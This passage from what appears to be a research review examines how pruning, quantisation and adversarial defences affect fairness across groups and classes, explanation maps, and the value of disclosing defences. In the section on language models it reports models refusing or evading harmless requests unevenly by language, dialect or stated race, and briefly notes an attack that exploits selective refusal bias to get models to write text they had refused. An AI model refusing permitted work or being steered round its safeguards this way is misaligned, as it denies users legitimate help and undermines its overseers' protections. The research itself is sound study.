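Here gₐ is the gradient of the group's loss with respect to the weights (not the pixels, as in an attack), and λₐ is the largest curvature of that loss. The distance d is the same for every group, so differences between groups must come from the slope (the size of gₐ) and the curvature. Suppose d is 0.5. If a group has a slope of 0.02 and a curvature of 0.4, its loss can rise by up to 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06. With a slope of 0.18 and a curvature of 2, the loss can rise by up to 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34.

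Small groups tend to have steep slopes because of where training stops. Training ends roughly where the gradients of all the images add up to zero, which doesn't require each group's gradient to be zero. With 900 images in one group and 100 in the other, the sum is zero when

900 · g_large + 100 · g_small = 0

so the small group's average gradient is nine times as large and points the opposite way. The network has settled where it suits the large group, and a small shift of the weights can hurt the small group a lot.

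The curvature depends on how close a group's images lie to the decision boundary, as measured by the network's confidence. For a two-class network that gives an image the probability f, part of the curvature is proportional to f(1 − f). This factor is 0.25 at f = 0.5 and about 0.01 at f = 0.99, so it is about 25 times as large for the less confident prediction. This confidence measure doesn't show how large a perturbation an attacker needs to change the prediction.

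The bound is also only an upper limit, so pruning might happen to move the weights in a direction that helps a group with a steep slope. But Tran and colleagues found the pattern the bound suggests when they pruned a ResNet-18 that sorted face photographs into five ethnic categories. "White" faces made up 42% of the data, and accuracy on them held steady or rose as pruning increased. Accuracy on "Others", which made up 7%, started much lower and fell a great deal further.

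### Cats, cars and adversarial training

Adversarial training produces large gaps between classes even when every class has the same number of images. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, whose classes are equal in size. The study used a version of ResNet-18 and attacked it with PGD at 8/255.

| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
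|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on cars by 4 points and raised robust accuracy by 66. On cats, it lowered clean accuracy by 24 points and raised robust accuracy by 17. The ordinary network had no robust accuracy on any class, so it was perfectly fair under attack by the gap measure, which is a reason to report worst-class accuracy as well.

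To explain why the hard classes fare worse, Xu and colleagues analysed a problem with two classes of equal size, one tightly clustered (easy) and one spread out (hard). In a simplified version, each example is a single number instead of an image. The easy class has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class has a mean of +2 and a standard deviation of 2. The classifier picks one boundary, and the attacker can move any example by 1.

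| Training | Boundary | Easy class, clean error | Hard class, clean error | Easy class, error under attack | Hard class, error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.34 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| Adversarial | +0.24 | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 35.2% |

The attack pushes both classes towards the middle. The easy class is dense, so many of its examples end up close together there, and moving the boundary slightly into the hard class's territory corrects more easy examples than it misclassifies hard ones. Adversarial training lowers the average error under attack from 25.3% to 23.0%, as it is designed to do, but only the easy class improves. Real cat images fared better than the hard class in this toy model, since their robust accuracy at least rose from zero.

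*DAFA* (2024) points to a different feature of hard classes, their similarity to other classes. Cats look like dogs, so an attacker can make a network mistake one for the other with only a small change to the image. A network that learns to recognise dogs under attack also does so partly by misclassifying more cats. The two accounts are compatible, since a class can be hard because it is spread out, because it is close to another class, or both.

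### Groups that are easier to attack

A network can be less robust for one group than for another even without adversarial training. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) call this robustness bias. One group's images lie closer to the decision boundary, so an attacker needs a smaller perturbation to fool the network on them. They illustrate it with two classifiers that clean accuracy cannot distinguish, because both score 100%. An attack within a given perturbation budget can fool the first on 70% of one subgroup and 30% of the other, and the second on 30% of both.

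DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack gave an upper limit on the distance to the decision boundary, and randomised smoothing gave a lower one. The two attacks agreed on which groups were more exposed in 708 of 755 comparisons. Agreement between smoothing and the attacks was weaker, and on CIFAR-100 it was not much better than chance.

Nanda and colleagues tested five standard networks and a smaller one trained from scratch on guessing people's ages from face photographs. Faces labelled "Black" tended to be easier to attack in every network, and faces labelled "Asian" harder. Other groups, such as people aged 15 to 25, were more robust in some networks and less robust in others. Networks pretrained on ImageNet already showed some of the bias after one pass through the faces, and it could persist through the rest of training. Nanda and colleagues say that guessing age from a face is a flawed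 task and that they use it only to show that robustness can differ between groups.

### When both are applied

Images near the decision boundary are easy to attack and, Tran and colleagues argue, easily misclassified after pruning. Adversarial training leaves images of cats closer to the boundary than images of cars, so pruning an adversarially trained network might add to the errors on cats. There is little direct evidence for this, and Tran and colleagues called the connection between pruning, robustness and fairness an open direction for research.

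Most results for pruned robust networks are averages over all classes. *HYDRA* (2020) reports that robust accuracy falls faster than clean accuracy as more weights are removed. After adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 8/255, a network with 75% of its weights removed kept 74% of the original's robust accuracy. On a ten-class test, an average loss of four points could mean four points in every class, or 40 points in one class and none in the others.

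The closest thing to a test of both comes from distillation, which trains a small "student" network to imitate a large, robust "teacher". *FERD* (2025) found that the students' robustness varied significantly between classes, even though they had trained on equal numbers of synthetic images from each class. But distillation trains a small network from the start, so this doesn't show what happens to cats when an engineer removes 90% of the weights from a network that already classifies them poorly under attack.

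### The price of protecting the weakest class

Xu and colleagues' remedy, Fair Robust Learning (FRL), checks each class's errors on held-out images during training. If a class does much worse than average, FRL gives that class's errors more weight in the loss or trains the class against larger perturbations. Extra weight alone didn't work well, because raising the weight on a class's errors near the decision boundary reduced those errors but increased its clean errors. Training the class against larger perturbations reduced its errors near the boundary without increasing its clean errors.

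Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, changed the labels instead. A teacher network labels each image with probabilities, such as 88% cat and 12% dog at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 sharpens that label to 98% cat, and raising it to 5 flattens it to 60%. Their method, ABSLD, lowers the temperature for classes on which the student does worse than average and raises it for the others, so the student gets the strongest training signal from the hard classes. They compared ABSLD with other methods on a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack at 8/255.

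| Method | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.03% | 46.44% | 16.80% |
| FRL | 82.29% | 46.54% | 28.10% |
| WAT, which trains for the worst class | 81.07% | 45.97% | 29.50% |
| RSLAD, distillation without a fairness step | 82.94% | 51.25% | 25.50% |
| ABSLD | 83.04% | 50.25% | 31.00% |

Compared with plain adversarial training, FRL improved the worst class by 11 points and lowered clean accuracy by almost two points, with no loss of average robustness. ABSLD is more fairly compared with RSLAD, which uses the same kind of distillation without the fairness step. ABSLD improved the worst class by 5.5 points over RSLAD and lowered average robustness by one point. That seems a good trade-off, but the weakest class still fails more than two-thirds of the time. On CIFAR-100, the weakest tenth of classes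 reached only 5.60% robust accuracy with ABSLD, up from 3.70% with RSLAD.

Evening out accuracy across groups in a pruned network can lower its average accuracy further. Tran and colleagues trained networks so that each group's loss stayed close to the overall loss, and reported little or no extra drop in accuracy on large networks. On a small network with 90% of its weights removed, applying the remedy after pruning cut the gap between the best and worst age groups from 13.4 points to 5.0. But average accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%, so some groups must have done worse than under ordinary pruning. At 70% pruning, the remedy lowered accuracy by three points and the gap grew slightly.

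### Data or method?

The same classes tend to be the least robust across networks. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) scored each class in 17 robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Cats scored lowest in 13 of the networks, and cars scored highest in ten. Shah and colleagues conclude that a class's vulnerability is probably a property of the data. They based the scores on each network's confidence, adjusted by a temperature that they chose to match the networks' clean accuracy, so the scores are weaker evidence than results from an attack. Shah and colleagues also found that more robust networks tended to have larger gaps between classes, which is partly arithmetic, because a network with no robustness has no gap.

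Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, analysed how data and method together affect the errors of a simple linear classifier. In one example, four features each separate two classes strongly, 48 separate them weakly, and one class is about seven times as common as the other. An ordinary classifier adds up all 52 features and misclassifies less than 0.1% of each class. The attacker can change each feature enough to cancel the signal in a weak one, so a robust classifier has to ignore all 48 weak features. With so little evidence left, it relies on one class being more common, and misclassifies half of the rare class but almost none of the common one.

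It takes both imbalanced data and robust training to produce the gap between classes. Ordinary training treats both classes well on the same seven-to-one data, and robust training in this model harms both equally when the classes are the same size. The data seem mostly to determine which group is harmed more, and the training method seems to determine by how much. FRL and ABSLD support this, since they raised the worst class's score by 11 and 14 points over plain adversarial training on the same images.

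*Prune Responsibly* (2020) gives a practical way to separate the accuracy gaps between classes that pruning causes from those that were already there. Its statistical model of each class's accuracy after pruning includes the class's accuracy before pruning.

### Quantised models and uneven refusals

For language models, the effect of quantisation on fairness depends heavily on the method. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models give favourable outcomes to some groups of people more often than to others. The table shows the gap between groups, in points, for two of the four models.

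| Version | LLaMA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| AWQ, 8 bits | 0.6 | 7.0 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| AWQ, 3 bits | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| GPTQ, 8 bits | 13.8 | 4.0 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Quantising LLaMA to eight bits with GPTQ more than doubled its gap, while quantising it to four bits almost removed the gap, although losing more precision might be expected to widen it. A gap near zero could also mean that the model had started to give nearly everyone the same answer. On a second test, stronger quantisation steadily reduced the share of unbiased answers in the text the models wrote, but the effect was under 2% when measured from the models' probabilities instead.

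*Fair-GPTQ* (Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin, 2025) changes the rounding so that it minimises both GPTQ's usual error and a penalty for treating groups differently. The four-bit model was less biased than the 16-bit original and kept at least 90% of the original's accuracy on standard tests, though a loss of up to 10% is substantial for a model that has to compete on those tests.

Safeguards can be uneven even before compression. Researchers usually describe a model that either refuses harmless requests from or about some people more than others, or protects some people less.

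*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini neutral prompts about different kinds of people in English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 prompts in English and none in Swahili, and 61.5% of the refusals concerned race or ethnicity. Gemini refused none in either language. GPT-5.2 most likely refused because it had learned to react to certain English phrases.

Dialect has less consistent effects. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), LLaMA-3.1-8B refused 5.46% of prompts in African American English and 2.85% in standard American English, even after training meant to make it fairer. Two other models hardly refused at all. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) counted evasive answers from Gemma-3 as well as outright refusals, which numbered only 38 in the whole experiment. The model evaded 28.6% of requests when the prompt stated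 that the user was Black, against 20.0% when it described the user as White. When the prompt was in African American English and did not state the user's identity, the model evaded 5.3%, only a point above the standard-English control.

*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models refused requests for abusive text more often when it targeted some groups than others, so they protected some people less. It also describes an attack that exploits this difference to get models to write text they had previously refused to write.

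The reward models that score answers during training may be part of the cause. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on African American Language than on standard English, and that these models steered conversations towards standard English even when the user wrote in the dialect.

Screening classifiers show a similar gap. *AfriGuard* (2026) trained a small classifier of 270 million weights to recognise unsafe text in English and African languages. It was competitive with much larger guard models but did better in English than in the African languages. The paper recommends such classifiers where computing power is scarce. Their low cost narrows a separate inequality, between people whose providers can pay for a strong defence and those whose providers can't, but an organisation serving Swahili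 speakers would still get less protection from the classifier than one serving English speakers.

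## What do compression and defences do to transparency?

Transparency can mean that people can find out why a model gave a particular answer, or that the model's owner discloses how it works and what protects it. Compression often changes the explanation even when the answer stays the same, and a defence that saturates a network's probabilities can erase some explanations. Disclosure seems to help attackers very little. In a study of 181 image classifiers, attackers gained at most about one percentage point from knowing that a model had a defence. But outside evaluators can't test a defence properly unless they know how it works.

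### When the explanation goes blank

A saliency map marks the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's answer. The simplest kind colours each pixel by the gradient of the class's score with respect to that pixel. The score can be the probability or the logit. For the network that tells 7s from 1s, with logits z₇ and z₁, the gradient of the 7's probability at pixel j is

∂p₇/∂xⱼ = p₇(1 − p₇) × (∂z₇/∂xⱼ − ∂z₁/∂xⱼ)

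With logits of 3 and 1, the factor p₇(1 − p₇) is about 0.1. If a defence multiplies both logits by 60, the factor shrinks to about 10⁻⁵², which rounds to zero, so the saliency map made from the probability is blank. The logit gradients grow 60-fold, but a saliency map shows only how pixels compare with one another, so a map made from the logits is unchanged.

Grad-CAM, a popular method for image classifiers, usually avoids the problem. It weights each channel of a late convolutional layer by how fast the class's logit rises with that channel, adds up the weighted channels and keeps the positive part (as defined in Park, Yang and colleagues, 2020, *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*).

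Gradient inhibition does more than scale the logits, so even a logit-based map may change. Suppose two hidden units have weights of 0.08 and 0.002 to the logit for 7, so the first weight is 40 times the second. With τ = 0.1 the weights become 0.18 and 0.102, and the first is less than twice the second. A map that now gives the second unit more credit is correct, because the network's output depends more on that unit than before.

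Some explanation methods, such as LIME, need only the network's outputs. LIME hides patches of the image and fits a simple model to how the probability changes. If hiding a patch narrows the logit gap from 120 to 80, the probability stays at 1.0000 and LIME gives the patch no importance. An auditor who has the weights can use the logits instead, as an attacker would. Such large logit gaps therefore mainly obstruct auditors who see only probabilities.

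### Clearer gradients after adversarial training

Adversarial training may make explanations easier to read. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, plotted loss gradients for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people notice. Against the adversarially trained networks, PGD with a far larger perturbation budget than in training often produced images that looked like real members of another class.

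Their explanation is that robust training makes a model ignore the many weak signals that an attacker can reverse. Hu and colleagues' example is a linear classifier for 5s and 7s, where the logit's gradient equals the weights. The ordinary version gave weight even to weakly informative pixels, while the robust version ignored them.

The evidence was a set of pictures, and Tsipras and colleagues called their experiments "only exploratory". *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) added numerical tests. These also favoured adversarially trained networks, but more interpretable gradients came with lower test accuracy on CIFAR-10. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that adversarial training with a small perturbation budget is enough to produce the effect, with accuracy close to that of ordinary training. *Optimism in the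 Face of Adversity* (2020) noted that the claims about human perception still rested mostly on visualisations.

In a later test on traffic signs, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller is Better*, instead found noisier maps after adversarial training with a budget of 0.01. A budget of 0.1 gave cleaner maps but lowered accuracy from 97% to 93%. They blame the noise on the low resolution of the images, but MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are small too. The effect is also less clear in their measurements than in their pictures. They used the Gini index, which is 0 when a map spreads importance evenly and 1 when a single pixel has all of it. Adversarial training lowered it by 0.03 to 0.05 on American signs and raised it by 0.01 to 0.03 on German ones.

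### Does a quantised copy have the same reasons?

Researchers check a compressed model's explanations in two main ways. An agreement test compares the model's saliency map, which ranks pixels by their importance to its output, with the original model's map for the same image to see whether the explanations are similar. A deletion test checks whether a map describes the model it came from by removing the highest-ranked pixels and recording how quickly the model's confidence falls. An insertion test instead adds those pixels back to a blurred image.

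Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, ran both on five networks with weights rounded to eight and four bits. The task was to tell pizza from steak or bikes from bicycles, and rounding lowered accuracy only slightly. The table gives the average correlation between the rounded network's map and the original's, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
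|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

The choice of network mattered more than the number of bits. Another measure was the overlap between the top 20% of pixels in each pair of maps, calculated as the area the two selections share divided by the total area they cover. EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps scored 0.143 at eight bits, barely better than the score of about 0.11 expected from two random selections.

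The deletion and insertion results were much steadier. The usual summary is the average confidence during insertion minus the average during deletion, so a larger gap means a more informative map. For DenseNet161 with Grad-CAM, the gap was 0.368 for the original and 0.364 at four bits. An explanation generated from the quantised copy can therefore be a fair account of that copy, even if it differs from the one the developer checked on the original.

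Low agreement doesn't always mean damage, either. MobileNetV2's original LIME maps had a gap of only 0.056, so they revealed little about the network, and the gap rose to 0.153 at eight bits. Rabbi and colleagues also found that the two Grad-CAM maps usually disagreed on images that only the original classified correctly. They conclude that the copy used different evidence. But if each map explains its own model's answer, the maps would differ anyway, because one shows the evidence for pizza and the other the evidence for steak.

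*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the deletion test's ranking of explanation methods depends heavily on what replaces the deleted pixels, such as black or blur. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that the test checks only the output, so the network may process the altered image differently and still give the same answer.

*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) reports that quantisation made language models' written explanations of their own answers less faithful on average, especially in smaller models, and that no quantisation method was consistently better than the others.

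### Pruning and what people see

Park and colleagues tested whether the strongest point of a network's attribution map, which shows how much each part of an image contributed to the prediction, fell inside an outline that people had drawn around the object. They counted only images that the network classified correctly. The point fell inside the outline for 80.2% of objects with the original VGG16, about 75% after they removed either 97% of the weights or 70% of the filters, and 67.3% with a much smaller network trained to imitate the original.

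The maps were repaired by adding a penalty during fine-tuning for any difference between the compressed network's map and the original's. With the filters removed, the share rose to about 81%, and the network also classified better. However, if a pruned network really does recognise buses by the road beneath them, a map that highlights the road is correct but fails the outline test.

Some studies found that light pruning helps transparency. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) pruned a ResNet-18 by up to 70% while accuracy stayed between 83% and 86%. Deletion scores for plain gradient maps were best at 20% pruning. The team also extracted the visual patterns that the network used to recognise parachutes, the only class they examined this way, and judged them by eye. From 30% pruning onwards, the patterns increasingly mixed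 canopies with water and unrelated textures. In *Less Is More*, Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023) had people evaluate explanations through 37,500 small paid tasks. Explanations from a VGG-16 with half its weights removed did better than the original's, while those from heavily pruned versions did worse.

Other studies found either no change or serious harm. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the units of a ResNet-50 stayed as interpretable as before until pruning began to lower accuracy. In *Evaluating Explanation Robustness to Model Pruning*, Tan (2024) removed only the least important neurons, and explanations collapsed while predictions hardly changed. Tan did not fine-tune the networks after pruning, which may explain part of the difference. The studies also used different measures. A pruned network's explanation map can differ from the original network's and still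 describe the pruned network accurately and look good to people.

The type of pruning might matter. Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues found in *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations* that deletion scores held up after unstructured pruning but fell after heavy structured pruning. However, they used a different network for each pruning method, so the network could be the cause of the difference.

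### What an attacker gains from disclosure

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) examines whether an owner should reveal that a model has a defence. The study tested nine transfer attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 and 4/255. A transfer attacker must choose an ordinary or a defended network as the substitute model. Attacks generally worked better when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended. The table shows the target's error rate on ImageNet under one attack, VNI-FGSM.

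| Attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

Fenaux and colleagues compared two games. In the Stackelberg game, the owner chooses first and the attacker sees the choice. The owner's best move is to defend the model, the attacker picks a defended substitute, and the error rate is 36.41%. In the Nash game, neither side sees the other's choice, and the owner does best by choosing at random, using the undefended model 21.53% of the time. The attacker's result is then the same with either substitute:

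0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 30.01 ≈ 36.07
0.2153 × 34.84 + 0.7847 × 36.41 ≈ 36.07

Disclosure therefore leaves this owner 0.34 percentage points worse off. It left the owner worse off in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the owner was 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet and no worse off on CIFAR-10.

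Learning that the target has a defence helps an attacker little, because a sensible attacker already assumes it has one. The choice of substitute model matters far more. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack built on a defended substitute added 17.19 percentage points to the error rate, compared with 4.61 for the best attack built on an undefended one. Earlier benchmarks used only undefended substitutes, so they made defences look stronger than they were.

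### Secret designs and outside evaluators

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published the rule that only a cipher's key should need to stay secret. The benefit of secrecy in the Nash game is compatible with this rule, because the owner can make its policy public and keep secret only the outcome of each random choice, like a key. If the owner announces that it uses the undefended model 21.53% of the time, at random, but hides which model is running, the attacker still can't do better than 36.07%, because both substitutes do equally well against that mixture. Fenaux and colleagues' disclosure game didn't include this option, since the owner had to commit to one model.

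The random policy would also be unwise in practice. The owner would gain a third of a point against transfer attacks, but would run an unprotected model a fifth of the time, with no defence against an attacker who can query it or copy its weights. Fenaux and colleagues exclude such attackers because owners usually guard their weights and can limit queries, but that doesn't hold for a compressed model on a phone.

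Evaluators lose much more from secrecy. A tester who doesn't know how a defence works can't design an adaptive attack against it, and may mistake a masked gradient for protection. An owner with a good reason to keep the defence secret can give outside evaluators the weights and code under a confidentiality agreement and let them publish the attack success rates.

### What a useful report contains

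A report on a compressed or defended model should let a reader repeat the tests and see who bears the losses. The first row of the table adapts the five settings that Merkle and colleagues list for describing a pruning method.

| Entry | What to state |
|---|---|
| Pruning | Share of weights removed; the rule for choosing them; whether it works layer by layer or across the whole network; when it runs; whether it removes single weights or whole filters; any retraining afterwards |
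| Other compression | Bits for weights and for activations, the rounding method, layers left at full precision and any fine-tuning data; for hashing, the number of stored values per layer |
| Defence | How it works, its constants (such as τ) and the layers it changes |
| Attacks | Loss, steps, restarts and random draws for each; at least one adaptive attack and one that needs no gradients; the substitutes behind any transfer attack |
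| Budget | The norm, and robust accuracy at several values of ε, including zero |
| Overhead | Training time, time per prediction, memory and energy next to the undefended model's, with the hardware and batch size |
| Groups | Clean and robust accuracy for each class or group before and after, with the number of test images |
| Explanations | The method, whether it uses logits or probabilities, agreement with the original, and deletion results with the replacement for deleted pixels |

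Short descriptions such as "four-bit" leave out the settings that matter, since the term covers both the GGUF copies that mostly kept their refusals and the AWQ copies that lost many of them. All the results should come from the copy that people will use. When a third party compresses a public model, the original developer's report no longer describes the compressed copy, and only the person who made that copy can fill in the table.
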